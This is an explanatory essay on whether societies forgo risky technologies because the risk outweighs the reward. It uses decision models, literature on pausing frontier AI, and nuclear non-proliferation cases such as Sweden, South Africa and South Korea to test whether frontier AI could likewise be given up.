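# Do states and firms give up risky technologies when the risk outweighs the reward, and would they give up frontier AI?

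## What does it mean to forgo a technology?

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes chosen not to build a technology that they could have built, or not to use one that they had built. A common explanation is that enough people thought the risk outweighed the reward. Some conclude that the same judgement could hold back artificial intelligence (AI). Nate Sharpe argues this plainly in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). He says that societies have at times refused to deploy dangerous technologies, so they can refuse again by pausing work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at nearly every intellectual task.

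The argument combines an explanation of the past with a forecast that AI could be forgone for the same reason. The risk-reward explanation is that a technology stayed unbuilt or unused because enough of the people who mattered judged its risks greater than its benefits. A reader can accept this explanation and still doubt the forecast, as most of the writers who have argued for it most strongly did to some degree.

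Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. Developers train a frontier model by adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well on the data they give it, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Compute is the capacity to do those calculations, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and a small number of factories make virtually all of them. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. AI systems also help to build their successors by writing code, helping to design chips and finding better algorithms. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024)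 described a feedback loop in which each generation takes over more of the human work on the next.

That loop is much of what people fear. Once a system works at the level of human experts, Aguirre expects a short step to one far above them, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably care about what people want. Humanity could lose control of it and then have no say in whether things went well. Others want the same technology as soon as possible. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this case in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs. They foresee great material abundance and cures that could lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive, so on their view each year of delay means more deaths.

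### What counts as restraint

Restraint means not developing, not deploying or delaying a technology that an actor could pursue and has some reason to want. Leaving a useless machine unbuilt is not restraint, as the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, using examples such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Neglecting a useful technology is not restraint either, because no one has weighed it up and turned it down. For example, nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, although Alexander Fleming had noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928 and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

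It also matters whether an actor stops before developing a technology or only before deploying it. The American nuclear physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the planning stage, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). A company that trains an AI model but keeps it from the public has stopped only before deployment, which is a much weaker restraint than never training the model. Peter Barnett notes that the files of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which anyone can copy, so a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other states that every copy was gone.

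Delay also differs from forgoing, which is restraint with no planned end. The early researchers on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium, a halt planned to end on a certain date or when a condition is met. By Grace's account, the field then continued under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments, which is a limit on use. A milder option is to slow down without stopping. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to do this, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

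Lists of past restraint tend to mix all of these, which makes the argument that societies can forgo technologies look stronger than it is. A technology that arrived ten years late is good evidence that societies can delay technologies, but poor evidence that they can do without them.

Cases also differ in who made the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by Grace's figures the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A regulator imposed that ban on vaccine researchers, whereas the United States itself chose to give up developing biological weapons, without preconditions. The computer scientist Bill Joy held up that choice as a model in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

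Whether forgoing a technology counts as a choice depends on the actor. A ban on a company is a government's choice, and a treaty is a choice by several governments to bind themselves. So any claim that "people judged the risk too high" needs to specify which people. For AI, the two obvious candidates are governments and the companies that build the models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could hold back in a competition over powerful AI, treats the state as the actor, partly because the government already buys AI from those companies for military use and may draw closer to them. It bases its case for restraint on American self-interest. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also addresses governments and calls for a ban. Aguirre (2025), in Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, thinks governments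 would have to stop the companies and then make agreements with one another to stop themselves.

### From relinquishment to a list of precedents

The modern argument about forgoing technologies usually starts with Joy's essay. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and because making them would one day require only knowledge, not large plants or rare materials. He thought the alternatives, such as defensive shields or moving off the planet, were undesirable, unachievable or both. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

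Joy's reading of the biological weapons case is a clear example of the risk-reward explanation. The weapons would take an enormous effort to create, after which hostile states or terrorists could copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never did the work. But Joy did not think this model would transfer easily to the new technologies. In 1945 the military and commercial sides of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. The new technologies had no such separation. Companies everywhere would pursue them, and checking that nobody cheated would require individuals to give up some privacy and firms some of their secrets. He could easily imagine an arms race, and he thought it would be very hard to end once it had begun.

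The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied within the year. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but objected that Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would be "economic suicide" and would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would pursue it. He did not object to narrower promises, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Both men agreed that some things were best left unbuilt, but they disagreed about how much of a technology anyone could give up, a question that is still open for AI.

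Joy had relied mostly on one success. Two decades later, Maas compiled a long list of others, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", weather control as a weapon, and an early Soviet internet. States had undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas argued that this record, though imperfect, is better than rational self-interest would predict and better than people at the time often expected. He also suspected that it understates how often states give up technologies, since unbuilt technologies leave few traces.

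Maas found only a few cases in which restraint reflected real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Other projects ended because they cost too much or looked unworkable, or because of political instability or infighting between institutions. So most of his examples support the claim that technologies often go unbuilt, but far fewer support the explanation that the risk outweighed the reward. He added that AI has few of the features that seem to have helped restraint in the past, such as a long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and a public that disliked it.

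Grace, writing four months after Maas, focused on a narrower question. In her experience, many people who feared that AI would kill everyone had dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. By "slowing down" she meant reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She did not consider this radical, because societies already do it to technologies of obvious value, and her examples included medical research, nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering. Her most telling example is the genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive. Countries have barely pursued it, even though they have no explicit agreement to refrain. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

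She offered the entries as technologies she would "guess" had substantial economic value, and she wondered whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belonged there, since they might not be useful. She thought the world probably would not avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she considered that delay well worth having. She tentatively concluded that people should try to slow AI in the near term.

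AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, later set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. By Joy's account, the United States gave up biological weapons for its own security, so his favourite example fails this test.

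Aguirre, in an essay that first appeared in late 2023, used the precedents to introduce a concrete proposal. He wrote that humanity had declined to develop, or had stopped advancing, human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. He argued that it should now decline to build AI that surpasses people in general, and proposed a worldwide cap on the compute that goes into any one model. He wanted the limit set near the capability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers have since gone well past that limit. His main argument was that rushing may leave no second chance, whereas a world that waits can still build the technology later, when it knows how to do so safely.

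The asymmetry is persuasive if waiting does little harm. Aguirre wrote that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the rewards, but people who are old or ill now might not. Grace had already admitted that delay could mean her own generation dying just before the world gets much better. Aguirre also conceded that companies under competitive pressure would need outside regulation to hold back, and that better algorithms would gradually weaken a compute cap. By 2025, Aguirre was writing that race dynamics make it very difficult for any party to stop alone.

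These lists overlap, but they are not independent. Grace took some inspiration from Maas's collection and thanked both him and Aguirre in her essay, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### "Someone will build it"

The opposing view is that if a technology is possible and useful enough, somebody will make it whatever anyone else decides. Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture sets no date, so it allows for long delays.

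Matthew Barnett and colleagues make the boldest recent case that societies can delay or regulate a technology, but that no one can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do, often to several people at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Civilisations with no contact separately developed irrigation, writing and metalworking. Of the standard counterexamples, they say that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that one generation without human cloning proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to confer any real advantage.

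The evidence about simultaneous invention shows that no lone inventor can keep a discovery from the world. It tells us little about what happens when many people decide against a technology, because every example is an invention that did arrive. The Cosmos Institute, in a reply to the essay, called the belief in inevitability closer to faith than to law, and complained that it excuses those who choose to speed up harmful technologies. A better argument for the pessimists might be the fate of past prohibitions. The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* lists inventions that societies have widely banned, including crossbows, blood transfusions, vaccines and the internet, and several are now part of ordinary life.

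A second version of the view concerns rivals rather than the logic of discovery. Roberto Tallarita's *Why would anyone build it?* (2026) examines why the makers of the atomic bomb built it and finds both versions among their reasons. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls advised the British that a uranium bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. They added that Germany might be building one, and that the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar weapon. Their fear of a German bomb outweighed their concern about the risk. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* (2025), reports the same reasoning inside AI companies today, that if they do not build human-level AI, someone less responsible will.

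Both camps cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Matthew Barnett and colleagues consider them the true test of whether humanity can control a technology with no substitute, and say humanity failed it because many countries built them. Maas counts them as a success for restraint because most of the states that started pursuing them stopped. These facts are compatible, but the two sides disagree about whether restraint has to be universal to count. For AI, the answer depends on the danger one has in mind. Each state or company that abstains somewhat lowers the risk that the owner of a powerful system will misuse it, but one builder may be enough to create a system that nobody can control.

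## What would the risk-reward explanation predict?

A company, a regulator and a society can agree on every fact about a technology and still decide differently, because each stands to gain or lose a different amount. A simple rule shows how this happens and lets us test the risk-reward explanation against historical cases.

Suppose one person or body must decide whether to go ahead with a technology. Let *p* be the probability that it causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *R* the size of the reward, in the same units as the harm. The decision-maker's share is the part of the total benefit or harm that falls on whoever decides. Let *h* be that share of the harm and *r* that share of the reward. A decision-maker who considers only its own gains and losses holds back when

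*p* × *H* × *h* > *R* × *r*

The left side is the harm it expects to suffer, and the right side is the benefit it expects to receive. Society as a whole receives all the benefit and suffers all the harm, so both of its shares are 1. It should therefore hold back when *p* × *H* is greater than *R*.

Two hypothetical technologies each bring a benefit of 100 and carry a 5% chance of harm. The harm would be 3,000 for technology A and 1,000 for technology B, so the expected harm is 150 for A and 50 for B. Three different bodies could decide whether to give each one up. The firm captures 40% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm. The regulator gets 2% of the credit if things go well and 10% of the blame if they go badly.

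| Who decides | Own benefit | Own expected harm from A | Own expected harm from B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | 150 | 50 | Stop A, allow B |
| Firm | 40 | 15 | 5 | Build both |
| Regulator | 2 | 15 | 5 | Stop both |

The firm and the regulator both judge the risk correctly, but their shares of the benefit and harm can lead them to choose differently from society. Dividing both sides of the rule by *R* × *h* shows that a decision-maker holds back when *p* × *H* / *R* is greater than *r* / *h*. Society stops a technology when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The firm stops only when the expected harm is more than four times the benefit, and the regulator stops when it is more than a fifth of the benefit. Only the ratio of the shares matters, so a firm with 10% of the benefit and 10% of the harm would choose as society would.

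So a firm can give up a technology without anyone changing their mind about the danger. If a new liability law raised the firm's share of the harm from 10% to 40%, the firm would drop A, where its share of the harm would be 60 against a reward of 40, and keep B, where its share would be 20 against the same reward. Liability has a limited effect, though, because a firm can't lose more than it owns, so it would bear only a small share of an enormous harm.

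Economists who model new technologies usually start from the gap between a firm's incentives and society's interests. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that firms can adopt a dangerous technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Their example is AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, note that a firm's incentives can also be distorted if it captures an unusually large part of the gains. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they note that a firm and a regulator who would agree if they knew everything may disagree under uncertainty because one of them minds risk more.

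The regulator's lopsided shares are also realistic. According to the AI Impacts essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and rarely answer for blocking something good. The essay's cases also make it harder to attribute restraint to fear. The total value at stake ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but it was often unclear who could have collected it. If *r* was tiny for everyone, the technology may have gone unbuilt because nobody stood to make much from it, without anyone weighing the risk.

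### The risk people perceive

Nobody who decides about a new technology knows *p* and *H*. They act on the risk they perceive, which can differ greatly from the risk that experts measure. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects.

Much of what psychologists know about how people judge risk goes back to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies. Two clusters of features explained most of the differences in how risky things seemed. The first was dread of consequences that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second was the unfamiliarity of hazards that are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by science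 or by the people exposed to them. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand these judgements because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online. One group gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill or injure far more people every year. A separate group scored only benefits and rated the two almost equally, with nuclear power at 58 and motor vehicles at 60. A government that went by these scores would restrict nuclear power before cars.

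The ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years, even though the actual danger of many of the items had changed. Dread had more influence than before. If perceived risk is this stable, the risk-reward explanation predicts that some restraint will outlast the danger that prompted it.

Dread is partly reasonable, though. Later studies found that it also goes with a lack of control and an unequal split of risks and benefits. People who live beside a plant and get little from it have a large *h* and a small *r*, so they would hold back sooner than society as a whole even if they knew the exact probability of an accident.

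Fox-Glassman and Weber also give a formula for risk taking that resembles the rule above. It multiplies perceived risk by a number for how much the person minds risk, then subtracts the result from perceived benefit. The formula uses perceptions rather than death tolls, and events can change perceptions quickly. People buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less as memories fade. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but according to AI Impacts, much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end.

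AI Impacts gives two readings of such accidents, and both may be true. The accident may have turned people against the technology, or people who already opposed the technology may have found the accident useful to cite. The accident is a cause only in the first reading. Dates can help separate the two, because opposition that was already strong before the accident must have had another source.

Discussion can change perceived risk even without an accident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after attending an event at Harvard University. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did raised it. The danger itself did not change during the event, although some attendees may have had good reasons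 to revise their estimates. Fear may also spread between technologies. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) reports that people who find one technological hazard threatening tend to feel the same about others.

Experts are better informed, but the risks that concern them most are not always the ones they rate most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by severity but eighth among the risks that most concerned them. Some of that gap may come from the survey's design, because experts rated severity only in fields they knew but chose their main concerns from the whole list.

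### When it pays to wait

The rule so far offers only two options, going ahead or holding back, but waiting is often better than either. Suppose a year of research would establish for certain whether technology B is harmful, and the delay would reduce B's benefit from 100 to 90. Building B today is worth 50 to society on average (100 minus an expected harm of 50). If society waits, there is a 95% chance that the research shows B is harmless and society gets 90, and a 5% chance that it shows B is harmful, in which case society builds nothing and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, on average.

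Building technology A at once is worth −50 on average and forgoing it is worth 0, but waiting is again worth 85.5, because the research would detect the harm however large it was. So waiting may be better than following the simple rule, whether the rule favors building a technology now or forgoing it for good.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, in *Quasi-option value*, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best choice available today, which makes it 35.5 for B and 85.5 for A. It depends on three conditions:

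- Decision-makers are uncertain about the harm or the benefit.
- They cannot undo the decision later.
- They can learn something useful in the meantime.

If society could learn nothing about B from research, the year's delay would waste 10. Even when delay is informative, waiting for B in the example stops being worthwhile once it uses up more than about 47 of the benefit. Waiting may also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is climate policy, where the planet keeps warming while governments postpone a decision. Delaying a medical technology also does permanent damage when patients die before it arrives.

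Whether it makes sense to wait depends partly on how people can learn more about the risks and rewards. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish between information that separate research can provide and information that people can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, so it makes sense to leave it standing while they work. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether oil is there, which strengthens the case for some drilling now. Fisher and Hanemann thought that separate research was usually more relevant to environmental decisions. Both kinds of learning plausibly apply to AI, since researchers can study existing models for longer but cannot observe a more capable model until someone builds it.

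Koh and Sanguanmoo put the two kinds of learning into one model. A firm learns by scaling up a technology, but it cannot reverse the step. If it waits, it learns more slowly and gives up gains, but it keeps the option of stopping later. They prove that a regulator who does not know how the firm learns, or exactly what it wants, gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit. The limit caps how far the technology can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

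Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion with an explicit rule. In their model, each sector of the economy should adopt the new technology when

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *G* is the immediate gain from switching, *μ* is the current belief that the technology will prove disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *L* is the value of the lost output and the damage from then on. If *η* were zero, any sector that stood to gain should switch at once, since it could always return to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, *μ* falls, and more sectors should adopt. Adoption should therefore be gradual, even for a planner who does not mind risk for its own sake.

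Their strangest finding is that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

If past decision-makers reasoned this way, history should contain many delays and moratoria, especially where research could settle the question. Those delays should end when the research is reassuring. Cases where decision-makers gave up a technology permanently should be much rarer.

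### The charge of circularity

Perceived risk makes the explanation more realistic but also much easier to abuse. A historian could see that a country never built a technology, conclude that its people must have thought the risk too high, and then offer that judgement as the reason. No refusal could then count against the explanation. The historian could also adjust the rule's five quantities after the event, along with the meaning of two vague phrases in the explanation, "enough people" and "who mattered".

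This problem has already come up in research on nuclear weapons. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) complained that scholars too often observed a state's decision and then worked backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. When a state showed restraint, they looked for whatever change in the world "must" have made it feel safer. Sagan proposed examining how governments actually made their decisions and testing other explanations against the same evidence.

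Sagan questioned the usual explanation for India's 1974 nuclear test, which was that India had to answer China's bomb. China had tested its bomb ten years earlier. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and scientists, who never asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision only ten days before the test. Gandhi's government was very unpopular, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admitted that this does not prove she acted for domestic reasons, but it is better evidence than a threat that scholars inferred from the outcome. Examining how leaders made the decision also works for decisions not to build.

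Testing the risk-reward explanation requires evidence of how decision-makers weighed the risk against the reward that is independent of the outcome. The best evidence is a record from before the decision, such as minutes or a memo, in which they compared the two. Explanations they gave afterwards are much weaker evidence because, as Sagan notes, leaders have an interest in presenting their choices as good for the nation.

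The risk-reward explanation also predicts that restraint will come after perceived risk rises and weaken after it falls, unless a law or treaty keeps the restraint in place. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to testing explanations of single cases, Collier (2011) calls this kind of check a hoop test. Failing it rules out an explanation, but passing it is not enough to confirm one. If a government cancelled a project in March and its officials first worried about the danger in June, the worry did not cause the cancellation. A February memo that clearly gave the danger as the reason for cancelling would be closer to what Collier calls a smoking gun. Finding such evidence strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only somewhat, because archives are incomplete.

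Comparing similar cases with different outcomes also helps test the explanation. France has built nuclear reactors far more readily than Italy, which banned nuclear power, though reactors work the same way in both countries. The risk-reward explanation predicts that Italians saw more danger or less benefit than the French, or that the people who decided in Italy stood to bear a different share of the danger or get a different share of the benefit than those who decided in France. Surveys and records could show that none of this was true. AI Impacts attributes such contrasts to local social norms, which may reflect a judgement about risk but may also persist among people who have never made one.

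### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Good evidence that people made a judgement doesn't show how much it influenced their decision. On the strongest reading, the judgement is necessary, so no one restrains a useful technology unless enough of those who matter think the risk exceeds the reward. A single case of restraint without that judgement refutes this, and Maas's collection of abandoned projects includes several that ended because of cost or political infighting. We can test necessity in a particular case by asking whether the people in charge would have gone ahead had they thought the risk small. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, consider claims about necessary conditions among the most useful to examine with such "what if" questions.

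On a more modest reading, the judgement is only one contributing cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a precise version of this idea, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises it. When a short circuit burns down a house, the fire also needs something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Those conditions would not have started the fire without the short circuit, but the house could have burned down in some other way. Likewise, fear of a technology might lead to restraint only where a single body controls the technology or a good substitute exists, while other technologies go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to fear. Collier's 2019 addendum to his guide adds that rival explanations need not exclude one another, so a government may cancel a weapon because it is both dangerous and expensive.

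The judgement might instead be sufficient for restraint, so that whenever enough of the people who matter think the risk exceeds the reward, they hold back. Cases in which people made that judgement and went ahead anyway, perhaps because a rival was building the same thing, would be evidence against this. A looser version is that the judgement only makes restraint more likely. One exception cannot refute that, so testing it requires comparing how often people held back when they judged the risk too high with how often they held back when they did not. Lists that contain only restrained technologies are not enough to make this comparison.

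A forecast that states and firms will give up frontier AI once enough people fear it relies on the assumption that judging the risk to outweigh the reward is enough to make them give up a technology. If that judgement is only a contributing cause, the forecast also needs evidence that the other conditions for giving up a technology hold for AI.

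## Why have states given up weapons they could build?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of states that started towards a weapon and then stopped. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (sixteen in another summary of Bleek's data), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later destroyed its weapons, so 22 of the 31 have none today.

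Not all of those 22 are examples of restraint. "Explored" can mean little more than commissioning a study, and Maas's tally in Verfassungsblog also includes programmes that states only considered. Some governments also did not choose to stop. Germany and Japan worked on a bomb during the Second World War and lost the war. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

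The count also leaves out countries that never looked into building the bomb. In 1996, Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme, and most of them had not done so. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged after India's 1974 test that ten more countries had both the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. The records of individual countries sometimes explain why the others held back.

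### Sweden, South Africa and South Korea

Sweden began work on nuclear weapons almost as soon as the Second World War ended. In a profile for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johan Bergenäs explains that Sweden mainly worried about the Soviet Union, whose conventional forces it could never match, so small battlefield nuclear weapons looked increasingly attractive. In 1948 the defence research establishment settled on a plan to make plutonium from Swedish uranium in Swedish reactors, without foreign help. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) recounts that officials tied this work to the civilian nuclear programme, partly from necessity and partly to disguise it. The planners envisaged about 100 weapons. By 1968, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), the country could have produced a bomb within a few years.

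Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme gradually. The supreme commander wanted the weapons, but the governing Social Democrats were split over them, and the party's women's federation firmly opposed them, as Jonter describes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019). The government kept putting off the decision. Meanwhile it paid for research into protection against nuclear attack, from which its scientists also learned a good deal about making the weapons. On 19 August 1968, Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

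Jonter attributes the outcome to growing public opposition, American discouragement, stronger international norms, and a conflict between the military and civilian sides of the programme. The conflict arose because American reactor technology and fuel were cheaper than Swedish equivalents but came on the condition that they not be used for weapons. Johan Wennstrom, writing in The Spectator, adds that the Social Democrats feared the issue would break up their party, that the armed forces worried about the cost, and that the United States promised to protect Sweden with its nuclear weapons.

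Only one argument in the Swedish debate was plainly about the danger of the weapon itself. Women who campaigned against the bomb said that owning one would make Sweden a target. This was a risk-reward judgement in the strict sense, and the women had influence over the governing party. But the record doesn't show whether their argument would have been enough to make Sweden give up the bomb without the cheap American fuel and the American promise.

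Sweden may not have given up the bomb for good, either. In *Atomic Bombast*, a study of Swedish decisions up to 1972, Cole cautions that the outcome was closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban. The NPT lets a member withdraw if its "supreme interests" are in jeopardy. Wennstrom notes that Sweden still has uranium, expertise and old blueprints, but no plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

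South Africa built six nuclear bombs during the 1980s and kept them disassembled in a secret location. It had no ally to rely on. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the bombs, and perhaps test one over the ocean, in the hope of shocking the United States into intervening. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the bombs had been a response to Soviet expansion and to the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975. He said the country no longer needed them because Angola had a ceasefire, Namibia had become independent and the Cold War was over.

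Sagan checked this account against the dates, and its first half fits them poorly. Preliminary research began in 1971 with the approval of the minister of mines. Scientists tested a scale model in May 1974, and the prime minister approved the construction of explosive devices later that year, before the Cubans came. Programme officials said nobody had consulted the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry. The nuclear and mining industries had apparently wanted explosives for mining, along with some scientific prestige, and the military purpose came later.

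De Klerk's explanation for dismantling the bombs holds up better, even if it leaves something out. Sagan points out that de Klerk asked for a report on getting rid of them in September 1989, immediately after becoming president and two months before the Berlin Wall fell. But the 1988 agreement on Namibia had already removed part of the threat.

This account may leave out officials' fears about who would own the bombs next. The South African government took the weapons apart before international inspectors could watch, and it burned the designs and the records of its decisions before telling the public that the programme had existed. Sagan takes this as strong evidence that officials feared the weapons would pass to the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement likely to win power, or be seized by white extremists. If so, the government made an unusual judgement about risk,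 because it expected to lose power. Its members would soon stop benefiting from the arsenal and might suffer if their opponents inherited it, whatever the bombs were worth to the country as a whole. The evidence is circumstantial, since officials rarely mentioned such fears in public and might have burned the blueprints to keep them from other countries.

South Korea, by contrast, had a powerful ally but nearly lost confidence in it. The United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. The programme depended on buying a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. When American officials found out, they threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors and made clear that the alliance was also at risk. Park's government cancelled the purchase early in 1976.

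Park remained interested in the bomb because Jimmy Carter was campaigning for president on a promise to bring the remaining American ground troops home. A nuclear scientist later suggested to American diplomats that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. The suggestion baffled the ambassador, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. It makes more sense if South Koreans no longer trusted the United States to protect them as promised.

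Park gave up the French plant because keeping it might have lost him the ally he was afraid of losing. Nothing in this history suggests that he came to think the bomb was too dangerous to own. Taiwan had even less choice. After a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected in 1988 with details of the weapons work, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor that work depended on.

### Which theory of restraint fits?

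Political scientists have long argued about which of these pressures matter most. Sagan compares three explanations. The usual one is security, the view that a state builds the bomb when it faces a grave military threat it can't meet any other way, and goes without if it has no such threat or has a dependable nuclear ally. The second is domestic politics, meaning the interests of the scientists, officers and politicians who gain or lose from a programme. The third is norms. Sagan suggests that weapons are partly symbols, like national airlines and Olympic teams, which governments acquire because they think a modern state should have them.

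Security explains the South Korean case well, because Park's interest in the bomb followed his doubts about American protection. It explains Sweden less well. The Soviet Union was no weaker in 1968 than it had been in 1948, and Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia within two days of Sweden's signing the NPT. Sweden ratified the treaty anyway. Security can still explain this if the Swedes trusted the American promise of protection, which was informal because Sweden was officially neutral.

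*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the security explanation similarly. After comparing several cases, it concludes that domestic politics and norms play a significant role but that security concerns shape both. That may be right about Sweden, where opponents of the bomb could argue their case more easily if the United States would defend the country. But if every other motive can be traced back to security, the theory could become circular in the same way as the risk-reward explanation.

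Argentina and Brazil are a better test. Both began programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced weapons, and in 1990 they jointly declared that they would abandon them. The two countries had not fought each other since 1828, so the security model implies that neither had needed a bomb. Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984 agreed. "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid," he said. "We have no threats" (quoted in the manuscript of Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). Yet the Brazilian armed forces were running a secret nuclear programme in those years. The lack of a threat had not kept them from starting it, so it can't fully explain why Brazil gave it up.

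Argentina had even less reason to stop on security grounds. In 1982 it lost the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, which should have made a bomb more attractive. Sagan prefers the political scientist Etel Solingen's explanation, which focuses on the economic interests in charge. New civilian governments in both countries depended on banks, exporters and monetary officials who wanted access to world markets and disliked expensive state projects. The nuclear programmes had served the military and the atomic bureaucracy, which had both lost power.

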